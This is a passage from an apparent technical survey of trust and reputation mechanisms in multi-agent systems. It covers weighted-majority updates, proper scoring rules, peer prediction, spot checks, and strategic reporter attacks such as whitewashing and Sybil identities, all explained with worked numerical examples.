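Wang and colleagues simulated one asking agent dealing with a target 50 times in each of 100 time steps. They tested six patterns of reporter behaviour, including steady, alternating, drifting and random ones, and tried discount factors from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.01. Average-β was competitive on every pattern but didn't always have the lowest error.

Another simulation had two reporters and a target that succeeded 90 per cent of the time. One reporter was accurate throughout, and the other became inaccurate after step 50. The asking agent's estimate of the target dropped from 0.90 to about 0.71, recovered to about 0.88 within five steps, and then rose slowly to 0.90. The inaccurate reporter's score fell from about 0.98 to 0.15 in roughly ten steps.

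Ten steps amount to 500 direct dealings with the target, far more than the 185 after which an agent in the earlier example could do without reports. By then the agent hardly needs reporters for this target, although what it has learned about them can help with other targets. Q, with 20 dealings, would change its scores much less.

Wang and colleagues also tested a reporter that was accurate at first and began to exaggerate its evidence halfway through, for example by turning 4 successes and 1 failure into 40 and 10. They found that Average-β lowered this reporter's score, while the other methods did not respond to the change. The formula alone does not explain this result, because against an observed rate of 0.80 it gives the exaggerated report a higher *q* (0.94) than the honest one (0.82).

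A test on real data involved predicting each of 1,034 ratings of five Amazon Marketplace sellers from the earlier ones, with the five-point scale converted to a range from 0 to 1. The best fixed discount kept 82 per cent of the weight of older ratings at each step and had an average error of 0.35. Trust in history had an error of 0.34 with no tuning. The improvement is tiny, but a designer could have found the best fixed discount only by trying every value on the same data. Both errors amount to well over one point on the original scale. The test measured how well past ratings predict a seller's next rating, so it provides no evidence about scoring reporters.

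All of these results depend on the assumption that agents have a fixed type. Their behaviour may follow a complicated pattern, but they don't respond to rewards or penalties, and they treat every partner alike. The results therefore don't cover a reporter that watches its own score and lies when the score is high enough to withstand the drop.

### Multiplying weights after each error

The multiplicative update comes from research on prediction with expert advice. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, considered a learner that must answer a series of yes-or-no questions using a pool of advisers of unknown quality. For Q, the question might be whether the next job will succeed. The algorithm has three steps:

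1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
2. Add up the weights behind each answer and choose the answer with the larger total.
3. When the outcome is known, multiply the weight of each adviser that was wrong by a fixed number *b* between 0 and 1.

If *b* is 0, an adviser permanently loses all influence after one error, but with a larger *b* the loss is gradual.

This method is appealing because it has a guarantee. *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* (Blum, 1998) gives a short proof for *b* = 1/2. Let *n* be the number of advisers, *m* the number of mistakes made by the best adviser, and *M* the number made by the learner.

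The total weight starts at *n*. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half the weight was behind the wrong answer. Halving that part reduces the total by at least a quarter, so after *M* mistakes the total is at most *n*(3/4)^*M*. The best adviser alone still has a weight of (1/2)^*m*, and the total can't be smaller than that. Hence (1/2)^*m* ≤ *n*(3/4)^*M*, which rearranges to

*M* ≤ 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*)

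If Q has 20 reporters and the best one errs 10 times, Q makes at most 34 mistakes, however many jobs it judges. With 1,000 reporters, the limit is only 48. The proof does not depend on how the outcomes arise or how the other reporters behave. If 19 of the 20 reporters in the first example coordinated their lies, they would defeat a crowd-based filter, but Q's limit would still be 34.

However, the guarantee is only relative to the best reporter. If the best of 20 reporters errs on 40 of 100 jobs, the bound allows 107 mistakes, which is no restriction. The proof also requires every reporter to answer every question, but in an open system Q asks different reporters about different targets, and some reporters leave.

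Littlestone and Warmuth extended the method to predictions anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner predicts the weighted average of the advisers' predictions, and an adviser's error is the distance between its prediction and the outcome. After each outcome, the learner multiplies the adviser's weight by any factor between *b*^error and 1 − (1 − *b*) × error. The learner's total error is then at most

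(*m* ln(1/*b*) + ln *n*)/(1 − *b*)

where *m* is now the total error of the best adviser. With 20 reporters, a best total error of 10 and *b* at 1/2, the limit is about 20.

*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) also predicts with a weighted average, but updates each agent's weight according to its contribution to the average's accuracy. After an outcome, the algorithm recalculates the average without the agent, then raises the agent's weight if the result is worse and lowers it if the result is better. An accurate agent that only repeats what others say therefore gains little. Littlestone and Warmuth's proof doesn't directly cover this version, because it assumes each penalty depends on the adviser's own error.

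### Yu and Singh's version for belief functions

Yu and Singh adapted the continuous version to their testimonies, which divide belief into three parts: for, against and undecided. A's testimony would be 0.8 for and 0.2 against, and C's would be entirely against. The asking agent multiplies the parts for and against by the witness's weight and moves the remainder to the undecided part. At a weight of 0.6, C's testimony becomes 0.6 against and 0.4 undecided.

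The agent merges the weighted testimonies with Dempster's rule. This rule multiplies the parts of different testimonies together, discards the products that contradict each other, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Once the agent has its own rating of the target, it converts each testimony to a probability:

probability = (for + undecided)/(1 + undecided)

It then multiplies the witness's weight by 1 − (1 − *b*) × error, where the error is the distance between this probability and its own rating. If *b* is 1/2 and the rating for S is 0.80, C's error is 0.80 and its weight falls from 1 to 0.6. A's error is 0, so its weight stays at 1.

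As printed, the formula measures the error after weighting. Weighting moves a testimony towards an even probability, so the measured error of C's lie shrinks each time. Five such lies would reduce C's weight to 0.22, compared with 0.08 if the agent judged the testimony as C stated it. The formula can also penalise honest witnesses. If A's weight had slipped to 0.9, an exactly correct report of 0.80 would convert to 0.75, and A would lose another 3 per cent of its weight.

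Yu and Singh tested the method in a simulated network of 100 agents, 30 of them deceptive. Ten deceivers inverted their ratings, ten exaggerated slightly upwards, and ten exaggerated slightly downwards. An upward exaggerator turned a rating of 0.5 into 0.55. Ten agents chosen at random rated all the others, and the researchers compared these ratings with the true ones every 500 cycles.

The average rating error fell from about 0.3 to below 0.05 after 8,000 cycles. The average weight of witnesses that inverted their ratings fell from 1 to about 0.2 after 5,000 cycles, while the weights of honest witnesses hardly changed. One randomly chosen agent sends a query in each cycle, so each agent sends about 80 queries in 8,000 cycles.

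The weights probably account for only part of the drop in error. At the start, every agent was entirely undecided about every other, so even honest witnesses had nothing to report. The agents also kept changing their neighbours as they learned, which helped them find more witnesses by referral. Yu and Singh attribute the improvement to the weights, but they describe no run with the weights switched off, which would have separated these effects. They did find that the number of witnesses had little effect. After 5,000 cycles, raising it from one to six reduced the error only from 20 to 17 per cent.

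### Whether the mistake bound survives

Littlestone and Warmuth's bound does not apply to this version. Their proof relies on the learner predicting a weighted average. If the average is far from the outcome, advisers with a large share of the weight must also be far from it, and the update reduces their weights. A large error by the learner therefore always reduces the total weight, which can't fall below the weight of the best adviser.

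Dempster's rule breaks this link because it treats agreement as extra evidence. Suppose two honest witnesses each testify 0.6 for and 0.4 against, about a target whose true rating is 0.6. The rule gives 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. Both witnesses have an error of 0, so they keep their full weights, and the asking agent makes the same error of 0.09 each time. For two perfect advisers and *b* at 1/2, the bound would limit the total error to 1.39, which the agent exceeds after 16 outcomes. Adding more such witnesses makes the prediction worse, and with ten the combined figure is 0.98.

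Yu and Singh don't claim the bound for their version, and their evidence is the simulation. To get the bound, an agent can keep their weights but predict with a weighted average. It would then lose the separate measure of how much is undecided, which was the reason for using belief functions.

### Speed, honest mistakes and changes of behaviour

The main difference between the two families is that an additive score follows a reporter's average error, while a multiplicative weight follows its total error. The table applies both to the worked example. Each false report is C's claim of 0 and 10, each accurate report is A's claim of 8 and 2, and Q observes 16 successes in 20 dealings each time. The multiplicative column uses *b* = 1/2 and judges reports as stated. The additive columns start at 0.50 and the multiplicative one at 1, so changes within a column matter more than differences between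 columns.

| Reports checked so far | Additive, nothing forgotten | Additive, 20% forgotten | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 false | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| 10 false, then 10 accurate | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.006 |
| 50 accurate | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 50 accurate, then 10 false | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.006 |

The multiplicative update reduces a liar's weight much faster. Even after 50 accurate reports, ten lies leave C with less than a hundredth of its weight. Under the additive update without forgetting, ten lies reduce a well-established reporter's score only from 0.83 to 0.72.

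Additive scores are also slow to separate reporters at the start. *MDForge* (2026), a system in which language-model experts vote on the design of molecular simulations, gives each expert one beta update after each completed trial. A task allows at most five successful trials, too few for the scores to settle. The paper describes the update as a way to avoid weighting an obviously unreliable expert the same as reliable ones.

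Additive updating works better for honest mistakes. C's ten bad reports may have come from a misconfigured sensor that it has since repaired. With 20 per cent forgetting, ten accurate reports lift its additive score to 0.79, but its multiplicative weight stays at 0.006 because the factor never exceeds 1. In the original algorithm, C could still regain influence, because only relative weights count and the other reporters' weights fall when they err. In Yu and Singh's version, C cannot regain influence, because a low weight turns testimony into indecision whatever the other weights are.

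Small errors cause a related problem in open systems. With *b* at 1/2, a reporter that is off by 0.05 each time loses 2.5 per cent of its weight at each check and has 8 per cent left after 100 checks. A newcomer starts with a weight of 1, so Q would trust an unknown agent about twelve times as much as this established reporter. The problem doesn't arise in Littlestone and Warmuth's setting, because their advisers all start together. An additive score doesn't penalise long service in this way.

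Littlestone and Warmuth offer a variant for cases in which the best reporter changes over time. It stops reducing a weight once that weight falls below a small share of the total, so a reporter that improves can recover within a reasonable time. The mistake bound then applies to each period separately. With 20 reporters, *b* at 1/2 and a threshold of 0.5 per cent of the total, Q makes at most 27 mistakes per period, plus about 3.1 for each error by the best reporter of that period. Without the threshold, Q makes at most about 10 mistakes over the whole history, plus about 2.4 for each error by the single best reporter over that history.

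*Distributed Online Life-Long Learning (DOL3) for Multi-agent Trust and Reputation Assessment* (Ramamoorthy, Gupta and Sundaram, 2024) adds forgetting to the multiplicative update. Observers of an online market share scores for sellers whose quality can change abruptly. Before each penalty, an observer raises a neighbour's old weight to a power between 0 and 1, which moves a small weight back towards 1. The logarithm of the weight then becomes a sum of past errors in which older errors count for less. With a power of 0.9, ten accurate reports would raise C's weight from 0.006 to 0.17. The algorithm also resets what it has learned at regular intervals.

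In the paper's simulations, DOL3 outperformed the competing models in 90 per cent of cases. The simulations compared whole systems, so they do not show how much the forgetting contributed. An observer can check a neighbour only on sellers that both of them watch. For other sellers, where it most needs the neighbour's opinion, it uses a preset level of trust.

Discounting helps when a reporter changes once and then stays the same, but it helps less against one that mixes true and false reports throughout, because an additive score settles at a level that reflects the mixture. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) examines this in a system where agents report each other's violations and a check then determines whether each report is valid. If an invalid report counts three times as much as a valid one, an agent that files equal numbers of each settles at a score of 0.25, and filing more reports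 in the same proportion doesn't lower it further. Under the multiplicative update, such an agent's weight keeps falling for as long as it keeps lying.

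## What to count as accurate, and what to do when no outcome is seen

The updates described so far reduce a reporter's weight for each error, and they were tested on the assumption that reporters do not react. A reporter that wants influence will choose its statements with the penalty in mind, so the error measure affects what it tells Q.

Suppose A believes that S succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and Q will compare A's statement with S's next job, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If A says 0.75, its error is 0.25 when the job succeeds and 0.75 when it fails, which averages 0.375. If A says 1, its error is 0 three times in four and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.25. A therefore scores better under absolute error by exaggerating. If Q squares the errors before averaging them, A expects the lowest average from saying 0.75, which is what it believes.

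| What A says | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The same holds for any belief *b* and statement *p*. The expected absolute error is *b* + *p*(1 − 2*b*), a straight line in *p*, so one of the extremes, 0 or 1, is always at least as good as any other statement. The expected squared error is (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*), which is lowest when *p* equals *b*.

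A *proper scoring rule* scores probability forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast gives a worse expected score. Squared error, or the Brier score, is strictly proper, while absolute error is not proper at all.

Several of the earlier methods use absolute error or something close to it, including Yu and Singh's update and Average-β, which approaches 1 minus the absolute error as the number of claimed dealings grows. The incentive to exaggerate is strongest when Q checks a report against a single job. If Q checks it against the success rate over 20 jobs, A's best report under absolute error is the median of the rates it expects Q to see. For a target that succeeds 75 per cent of the time, that median is 15 out of 20, so A gains nothing by exaggerating. TRAVOS doesn't reward exaggeration either,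 because a reporter that says 1 about such targets builds up a record of outcomes that don't match the top bin.

### Reporters that want more weight

In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) studied the multiplicative update with reporters that choose their statements to maximise their expected weight. They proved that honesty is the best choice exactly when the factor applied to the weight is a proper scoring rule. One such factor is 1 − η(*p* − *r*)², where *p* is the reported probability, *r* is the outcome and η sets the size of the penalty. Reporters can't raise their combined expected weight by colluding, because honesty already maximises each reporter's expected weight.

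Scoring by absolute error rewards exaggeration, which can hide useful information. In one of their examples, one reporter believes the chance of success is 0.49 and another believes it is 1. The average, 0.745, clearly favours success. But the first reporter does best by saying 0, so the learner sees one vote for each outcome and has to break a tie.

"Online Prediction with Selfish Experts" calculates worst-case error for a learner whose own losses are absolute errors. If the learner must answer yes or no and reporters are honest, the weighted majority algorithm's total error is at most about twice that of the best reporter. If reporters are selfish and the update uses absolute error, the total can be four times the error of the best reporter's true beliefs. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), where *p* is the reported probability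 of yes. Using it for the update makes honest reporting the best strategy again and limits the ratio to 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A learner that may randomise can lower the ratio to 2.62 with a version of the Brier score.

With honest reporters, a randomising learner's ratio would approach 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved that, under mild conditions, no weight update achieves this with selfish reporters and absolute losses. The problem disappears if the learner measures its own losses by squared error, because the standard update already makes honesty the reporters' best choice.

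These ratios describe the worst case. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's simulation, ten reporters switched at random between being well and badly informed. After 200,000 rounds, the updates based on proper scoring rules had a total error about 0.3 per cent above the best reporter's. The total error of the standard update, under which reporters exaggerated, was still 14 per cent above the best reporter's.

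Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that reputation is relative. Doubling every reporter's weight gives nobody more influence, so a reporter should care about its share of the total. Scoring by squared error alone then no longer guarantees honesty. Suppose a reporter believes that a job has an even chance of success, two others say 0, and Q multiplies each weight by 1 minus half the squared error. If the job succeeds, the others lose half their weight, so whatever weight the reporter keeps is a larger share of the total. The reporter therefore does best by saying about 0.53 instead of 0.5. The incentive is very weak, though, since this raises its expected share by only about 0.0002.

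Their solution, the Weighted-Score Update, changes the shares directly:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own error − average error))

The average weights each reporter's error by that reporter's share. If S's next job succeeds, A's squared error is 0.06 and C's is 0.84. With equal starting shares and η = 1/2, A's share then rises to 0.60 and C's falls to 0.40. A reporter's own error enters the formula linearly, so lowering its expected error always raises its expected share. Over *T* jobs with *K* reporters, the learner's total error exceeds the best reporter's by at most 2√(*T* ln *K*), which is about 110 for 20 reporters and 1,000 jobs.

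This guarantee of honesty covers only reporters that look one step ahead. A reporter that plans further may gain by misreporting now, although the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples are very small. They propose ELF-X for such reporters. After every outcome, it holds a lottery for one point, and a reporter's chance of winning rises with how far its score exceeds the average. The learner follows the reporter with the most points. Freeman and colleagues tested ELF-X and the Weighted-Score Update on forecasts of 267 American football games. The Weighted-Score Update did almost exactly as well as the ordinary multiplicative update, while ELF-X did worse, particularly with many forecasters.

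The lottery prevents a distortion that arises when a learner follows the top scorer. In an example from *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021), an event has an even chance of happening. Alice says 0.5, Bob says 0.9 and Charlie says 0.1. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she can't win, because Bob has the top score if the event happens and Charlie has it if it doesn't. She could raise her chance of winning from 0 to one half by saying 0 or 1. The paper also proves that a common family of learning algorithms is approximately truthful even for reporters that plan ahead, meaning that any statement too far from a reporter's belief is worse for it than some other statement, whatever the other reporters do.

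*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first method that is exactly truthful for such reporters and whose average error provably approaches the best reporter's. The method redraws the lotteries for all past outcomes before each new choice. Its excess error grows roughly with √(*TK*) instead of √(*T* ln *K*). Ignoring constants and smaller factors, this is about 2.6 times as much with 20 reporters and 12 times as much with 1,000. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no exactly truthful method can avoid this increase, but they have not proved it.

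All these results assume that a reporter cares only about its weight. C also wants Q to turn S down, and will accept a lower weight if S's lost business is worth more to C. A proper scoring rule ensures that C can't expect to gain weight by exaggerating, but it can't remove this outside motive.

### Accurate reports that add nothing

Suppose half of all targets succeed 90 per cent of the time and the other half 70 per cent. A reporter that always reports 0.80 has an expected squared error of 0.16, while one that reports each target's exact rate has 0.15. The scores are close, but only the second reporter can help Q choose between targets.

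TRAVOS is open to the same problem. If half of Q's jobs succeed overall, a reporter that claims 50 successes and 50 failures for every target will build up a matching record in the middle bin. After 100 outcomes its ρ is about 0.96, and each new claim counts as almost 70 dealings, while A's informative report in the worked example counts as 3. Adding the uninformative report would move Q's estimate for S from 0.60 to 0.51 and make Q much more confident in the new estimate.

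Q can instead score a reporter by how much its report improves the combined forecast. The Influence Limiter, a scheme for recommender systems, rewards reporters similarly. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* contrasts this approach with scoring each agent by squared error. In its model, the outcome depends on the average of the agents' private beliefs, which are correlated. An agent minimises its expected squared error by reporting its estimate of that average, which mixes its own information with guesses about everyone else's. Averaging these reports then no longer gives the right forecast.

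To score by contribution, suppose Q averages A's 0.75 and C's 0.08, and the job succeeds. The squared error is 0.342. Without A it would have been 0.846, so A's contribution is 0.504. Without C it would have been 0.0625, so C's contribution is −0.280.

But this measure doesn't distinguish a reporter who did the work from one who copied it. If a reporter B copies A's report, A and B each contribute 0.12, because when Q removes one report, the other remains. The measure can also bring back exaggeration. The paper argues that paying agents for their contribution makes honesty the best strategy, but with a plain average this depends on the other reports being honest. If A expects C to report 0.08, A's honest report of 0.75 would leave the average at 0.42. A can bring the average closer to what it believes by reporting 1.

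### How many outcomes it takes to judge a reporter

Even with a good measure, Q needs enough outcomes to tell skill from luck. Suppose a reporter gives yes-or-no predictions and Q wants to know whether it is right 70 per cent of the time or is only tossing a coin. Q accepts a 5 per cent risk of trusting a coin and a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a good reporter. The usual approximation for the number of outcomes is

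*n* = (1.645 × (√(0.5 × 0.5) + √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5))²

which gives about 62. Q would trust a reporter that got at least 38 of them right. The number depends heavily on how good the reporter is.

| Share of predictions that are right | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 265 |
| 70% | 62 |
| 80% | 24 |
| 90% | 11 |

Comparing a reporter with a coin toss makes sense only if about half of all jobs succeed. If 80 per cent succeed, a reporter that always says yes is right 80 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the jobs. Q also has to allow for the number of reporters it tests, because if 20 reporters guess at random, on average one will pass a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate.

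Finding the best reporter in a group takes more outcomes than distinguishing one reporter from a coin flip. If all 20 reporters in a group are honest, Frongillo and colleagues' bound is about 1,200 outcomes to pick, with 95 per cent probability, one whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average squared distance from the true probabilities. For ELF, which gives reporters no reason to lie, the bound is about 70,000 outcomes. Both bounds are for the worst case, and Q would usually need fewer.

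A newcomer may never accumulate 62 outcomes with Q. A strict test would exclude most honest newcomers for their whole stay, while a gradual weight gives them some influence earlier at the risk of admitting bad reporters. Q can shorten the wait by checking reports it didn't use. If Q hires S on A's advice, it can still ask a newcomer about S before the job and compare the answer with the outcome. This takes only a message, and Q can test many newcomers on the same job.

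### Bad reports that prevent their own test

Q sees an outcome only if it hires the target. If Q believes C in full, its estimate for S is 0.42, and it may well give the job to someone else. C has then achieved what it wanted, and Q never sees an outcome that contradicts the false report. False praise is easier to detect because it leads Q to hire the target and see the outcome.

The outcomes Q sees are also a skewed sample. Q goes ahead despite a bad report mainly when its other evidence for the target is strong, and such targets tend to be good. A reporter that honestly warns Q about bad targets will therefore seem too pessimistic. Q heeds most of the reporter's correct warnings and so never sees the outcomes that would confirm them, while it is more likely to ignore the mistaken ones and count them against the reporter.

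Q can correct this by occasionally hiring a target that it would otherwise reject. If it hires a random 10 per cent of these targets, it can count each resulting outcome ten times to stand in for the ones it missed. Learning this way is slow and expensive, because Q needs 620 such targets to collect 62 outcomes, and many of the 62 trial jobs will fail. Small trial jobs reduce the loss, but a target may do small jobs well and neglect large ones.

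Freeman and colleagues use random trials for a related problem, in which the learner always sees the outcome but hears from only one reporter per job. Their algorithm usually picks a reporter according to the shares and sometimes picks one at random. It divides the chosen reporter's error by the probability of choosing that reporter, so that errors by rarely chosen reporters are not undercounted. With 20 reporters and 10,000 jobs, their settings make 11 per cent of the choices random.

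Hearing from one reporter at a time weakens the guarantee considerably. Over a million jobs with 20 reporters, the bound on excess error is about 197,000, compared with 3,500 when the learner hears from everyone. The algorithm did much better than its bound in tests on the football forecasts. But *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) reports that in the worst case the algorithm's excess error grows at least in proportion to *T*^(2/3), no matter how the designer sets it up. The bound for Komiyama and colleagues' exactly truthful method for this setting grows at nearly the same rate.

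### Spot checks with known answers

Q can test a source without risking a job by asking questions to which it already knows the answer. In *Reliable Information Acquisition in the Presence of Malicious Sources* (Staab, 2010), the asking agent mixes such questions, called challenges, with real ones in random order. The source returns all the answers together, and the agent checks the answers to the challenges. It uses the number of wrong ones to estimate how many of the other answers are wrong.

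Suppose Q sends 10 real questions and 10 challenges, and starts by assuming that every total number of wrong answers is equally likely. If the source answers every challenge correctly, there is a 91 per cent chance that at most 2 of the real answers are wrong. A source that doesn't know which questions are challenges can only choose how many false answers to give. If Q rejects the whole batch when any challenge is answered wrongly, the source's chances of having the batch accepted are as follows.

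| False answers among the 20 | Chance that Q accepts the batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 1.6% |

The extra questions, or challenges, double the traffic in this case. Staab shows how to choose their number by weighing the burden of each challenge against the harm of misjudging how many answers are wrong. With 10 real questions, the best number of challenges is zero if miscounting the wrong answers by one is as bad as sending one challenge, 4 if it is five times as bad, and 8 if it is ten times as bad.

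A source can learn to recognise challenges if Q reuses them. If it answers a batch correctly and one of the questions later appears in a different batch, that question was probably a challenge. To prevent this, Staab has Q resend a rejected batch with the same challenges and use fresh ones for every new set of real questions, so any two batches are either identical or have no question in common. The method uses up known answers quickly, and Q gains new ones only by dealing with more targets.

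In the worked example, Q's challenges would be questions about targets it knows well. They would detect a reporter that lies often or at random, but C may lie only about its rival, S. Q can't use S as a challenge because it doesn't already know the answer. C could therefore answer all ten challenges honestly and still lie about S. To catch C, Q would need challenges about C's other rivals, which requires knowing who they are. An honest reporter can also fail a challenge if the target treats that reporter differently from how it treats Q.

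### Comparing reporters with one another

When neither outcomes nor known answers are available, *peer prediction* pays each reporter according to how well its report predicts another reporter's. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) applies a proper scoring rule to this prediction. The reporter states only what it experienced, and the system works out what that experience implies about the other report.

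Suppose S is equally likely to be a good target, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time, or a bad one, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If A's job succeeded, S is more likely to be good, and the chance that another client also had a success is 0.66. If A's job failed, that chance is 0.41. The system treats a report of success as a forecast of 0.66 and a report of failure as a forecast of 0.41, then compares the forecast with what another client reports. If A had a success, its expected squared error is 0.22 if it reports truthfully and 0.29 if it lies.

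Honesty is thus A's best choice if the other client is honest. This makes honest reporting a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Payments can also be large enough to make up for the effort of reporting. In an earlier version of the scheme, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) balance the budget. Each reporter has to predict another reporter's statement, and they charge the resulting payment to someone other than those two.

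The weakness is the assumption that other clients are honest. If the other client always reports failure, A's expected error is 0.44 for honestly reporting its success and 0.17 for reporting failure. Everyone reporting failure is therefore also an equilibrium, even though those reports don't depend on what S did. C and three allies that repeat its lie would earn more than A. By contrast, collusion can't raise a group's expected score when a proper scoring rule is applied to real outcomes.

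Later designs compare reports about several targets to try to make the honest equilibrium the best paid one. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this can't work in general for mechanisms that have no advance information about how reports should be distributed. Reporters can usually observe, with little effort, something that others will also observe. Students who grade each other's essays, for example, could all base their marks on length without reading the essays. The mechanism only compares the marks, so it can't distinguish marks based on length from marks based on quality. Gao and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as mixed, with people reporting truthfully in some studies and settling on uninformative answers in another.

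They also compared peer prediction with a simpler scheme that checks a few reports against a trusted evaluation and pays a fixed amount for the rest. A reporter will take care if the chance of a check, multiplied by the extra reward for a careful report, covers the cost of the effort. If care costs 1 and earns 5 more when checked, checking 20 per cent of reports is enough, whatever the other reporters do. Every peer-prediction mechanism they examined, when added to the checks, required at least as many checks to make honesty the best equilibrium. This is because payments for agreement also reward reporters for staying with a lazy group, which weakens the incentive from the checks.

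Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, qualify this conclusion. They let reporters choose any level of effort and ask how much a designer must pay to get a given level, instead of how many checks it needs. They cite simulations in which peer prediction responded to changes in effort about as well as checking 20 per cent of tasks, provided reporters were already working reasonably hard. But they assume that reporters truthfully pass on whatever they observe, so their result supports peer prediction as a remedy for carelessness, which is not C's problem.

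Peer prediction also requires different clients' experiences of a target to be related. Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, point out that this is true of a web service that runs the same program for everyone, but may not be true of a barber who decides how much care to take with each customer. If S works hard for A and neglects other clients, A's good experience is little help in predicting their reports, and the payments may no longer favour honesty.

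For such targets, Jurca and Faltings propose a scheme based on repeat business. The provider can first admit a failure and refund the client. If it instead claims the service was good and the client disagrees, the provider's reputation suffers and the client pays a small fine. A client that keeps complaining about bad service despite the fine gains a reputation for honesty, and the provider then does better to serve it well. However, the fine can deter justified complaints, particularly from clients with no good alternative. The main analysis assumes that clients want good service. For buyers who set out to ruin a provider, as C does, they offer only initial estimates of the damage.

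## Reporters who exploit their own track record

Even under a proper scoring rule, C may build up a good record so that when it lies about S, Q will believe it. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, point out that researchers often test trust systems against simple agents that cheat at random, and seldom against an attacker trying to defeat the system. Most liars in the simulations described so far likewise followed a fixed rule.

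### Saving up weight for a lie

Suppose C starts by giving Q accurate warnings about bad targets. Q tries some of these targets on small jobs and sees 1 success and 19 failures. In TRAVOS, that record gives C a ρ of 0.94 in the lowest bin. C then makes its false claim that S failed ten times out of ten. Q counts the claim as 0.2 successes and 8.9 failures, and its estimate for S falls to 0.27, compared with 0.60 when C had a bad record. If C claimed 10,000 failures, the estimate would fall to 0.06.

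C risks very little by lying. If Q hires S anyway and the job succeeds, C's ρ falls only to 0.85. More likely, Q turns S down and sees no outcome, so C's next lie will carry just as much weight.

C can also mix true and false reports indefinitely. Suppose nine in ten of its very unfavourable reports are about targets that succeed only 10 per cent of the time, and the tenth is about a rival that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Even if Q hires all these targets, 17 per cent of the jobs will succeed, which is still within the 0 to 0.2 bin. C's ρ will be about 0.75 after 100 outcomes and 0.99 after 1,000. C could lie in up to one in seven of these reports before the success rate left the bin. Yu and Singh's multiplicative weight, by contrast, would fall with every lie.

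Salehi-Abari and White (2010) studied agents that alternate between cooperating and cheating in their dealings. They proved that such an agent can always exploit four kinds of trust model indefinitely, including Yu and Singh's model and probabilistic models, by choosing the right cycle length. No single cycle length works forever against a fifth model, AER, because the agent has to cooperate more times in each successive cycle to regain the same level of trust.

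### New identities and groups of identities

A reporter with a bad record can return under a new identity. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) calls this the change-of-identities problem, and others call it whitewashing. After its earlier lies C had a ρ of 0.00002, but under a new name it gets a newcomer's 0.20. Yu and Singh's update would give the renamed C a full weight of 1. If new identities are free, no punishment can leave a reporter worse off than a newcomer for long. Q can make whitewashing less useful by giving newcomers less influence, but honest newcomers then lose influence too.

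One party can also run many identities, called Sybil identities. If Q checks reports against its own outcomes, these identities gain nothing by just vouching for each other, but they can stage the outcomes. One identity acts as the target and does ten small jobs well for Q. Any other identity that praised the target before each job then has 10 successes and no failures in the top bin, which gives it a ρ of 0.91. Twenty reporters can build their records on the same ten jobs and then all praise a bad accomplice. TRAVOS keeps praise and criticism apart, so this record would not make their criticism of S more credible, but it would in a system that keeps one running score per reporter.

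Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Pye (2008), in *Robust Content-Driven Reputation*, describe a related attack on systems in which many people edit shared content. The attacker uses a "sacrificial" identity to damage the content and a main identity to earn reputation by repairing it. The same attack would work on a scheme that rewards reporters for improving a forecast, with one identity making the forecast worse and another correcting it.

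### Capping harm at the good already done

The Influence Limiter gives a reporter only as much power to do harm as it has earned by doing good. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), describe it for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what a user will like. In the worked example, Q is the user and S is the item. The algorithm handles reports one at a time:

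1. When a report arrives, Q notes how far it moves the current prediction.
2. When Q sees the outcome, it compares the prediction's error before and after that move. A smaller error adds to the reporter's balance and a larger one reduces it.
3. Before using the reporter's next report, Q works out the most harm it could do and shrinks its effect until that harm is no more than the balance.

Every reporter starts with an allowance of *c*/*n*, where *n* is the largest number of identities that Q expects one attacker to control and *c* is the total damage Q will accept from that attacker.

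Suppose *c* is 1 and *n* is 20, so the allowance is 0.05, and Q uses squared error. Q's prediction for S is 0.50 when C, a newcomer, reports 0.08. If Q adopted C's figure and the job succeeded, the error would rise from 0.25 to 0.85. The limiter lets C lower the prediction only to 0.45, where the error would be 0.30. If the job fails, C's report has reduced the error by about 0.045, which raises C's balance to 0.095. On the next job, C could lower a prediction of 0.50 to 0.41.

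If the job succeeds, C has used up its whole allowance and has no influence left. The same could happen to an honest reporter after one unlucky outcome, so a practical version should let a reporter risk only part of its allowance on each report.

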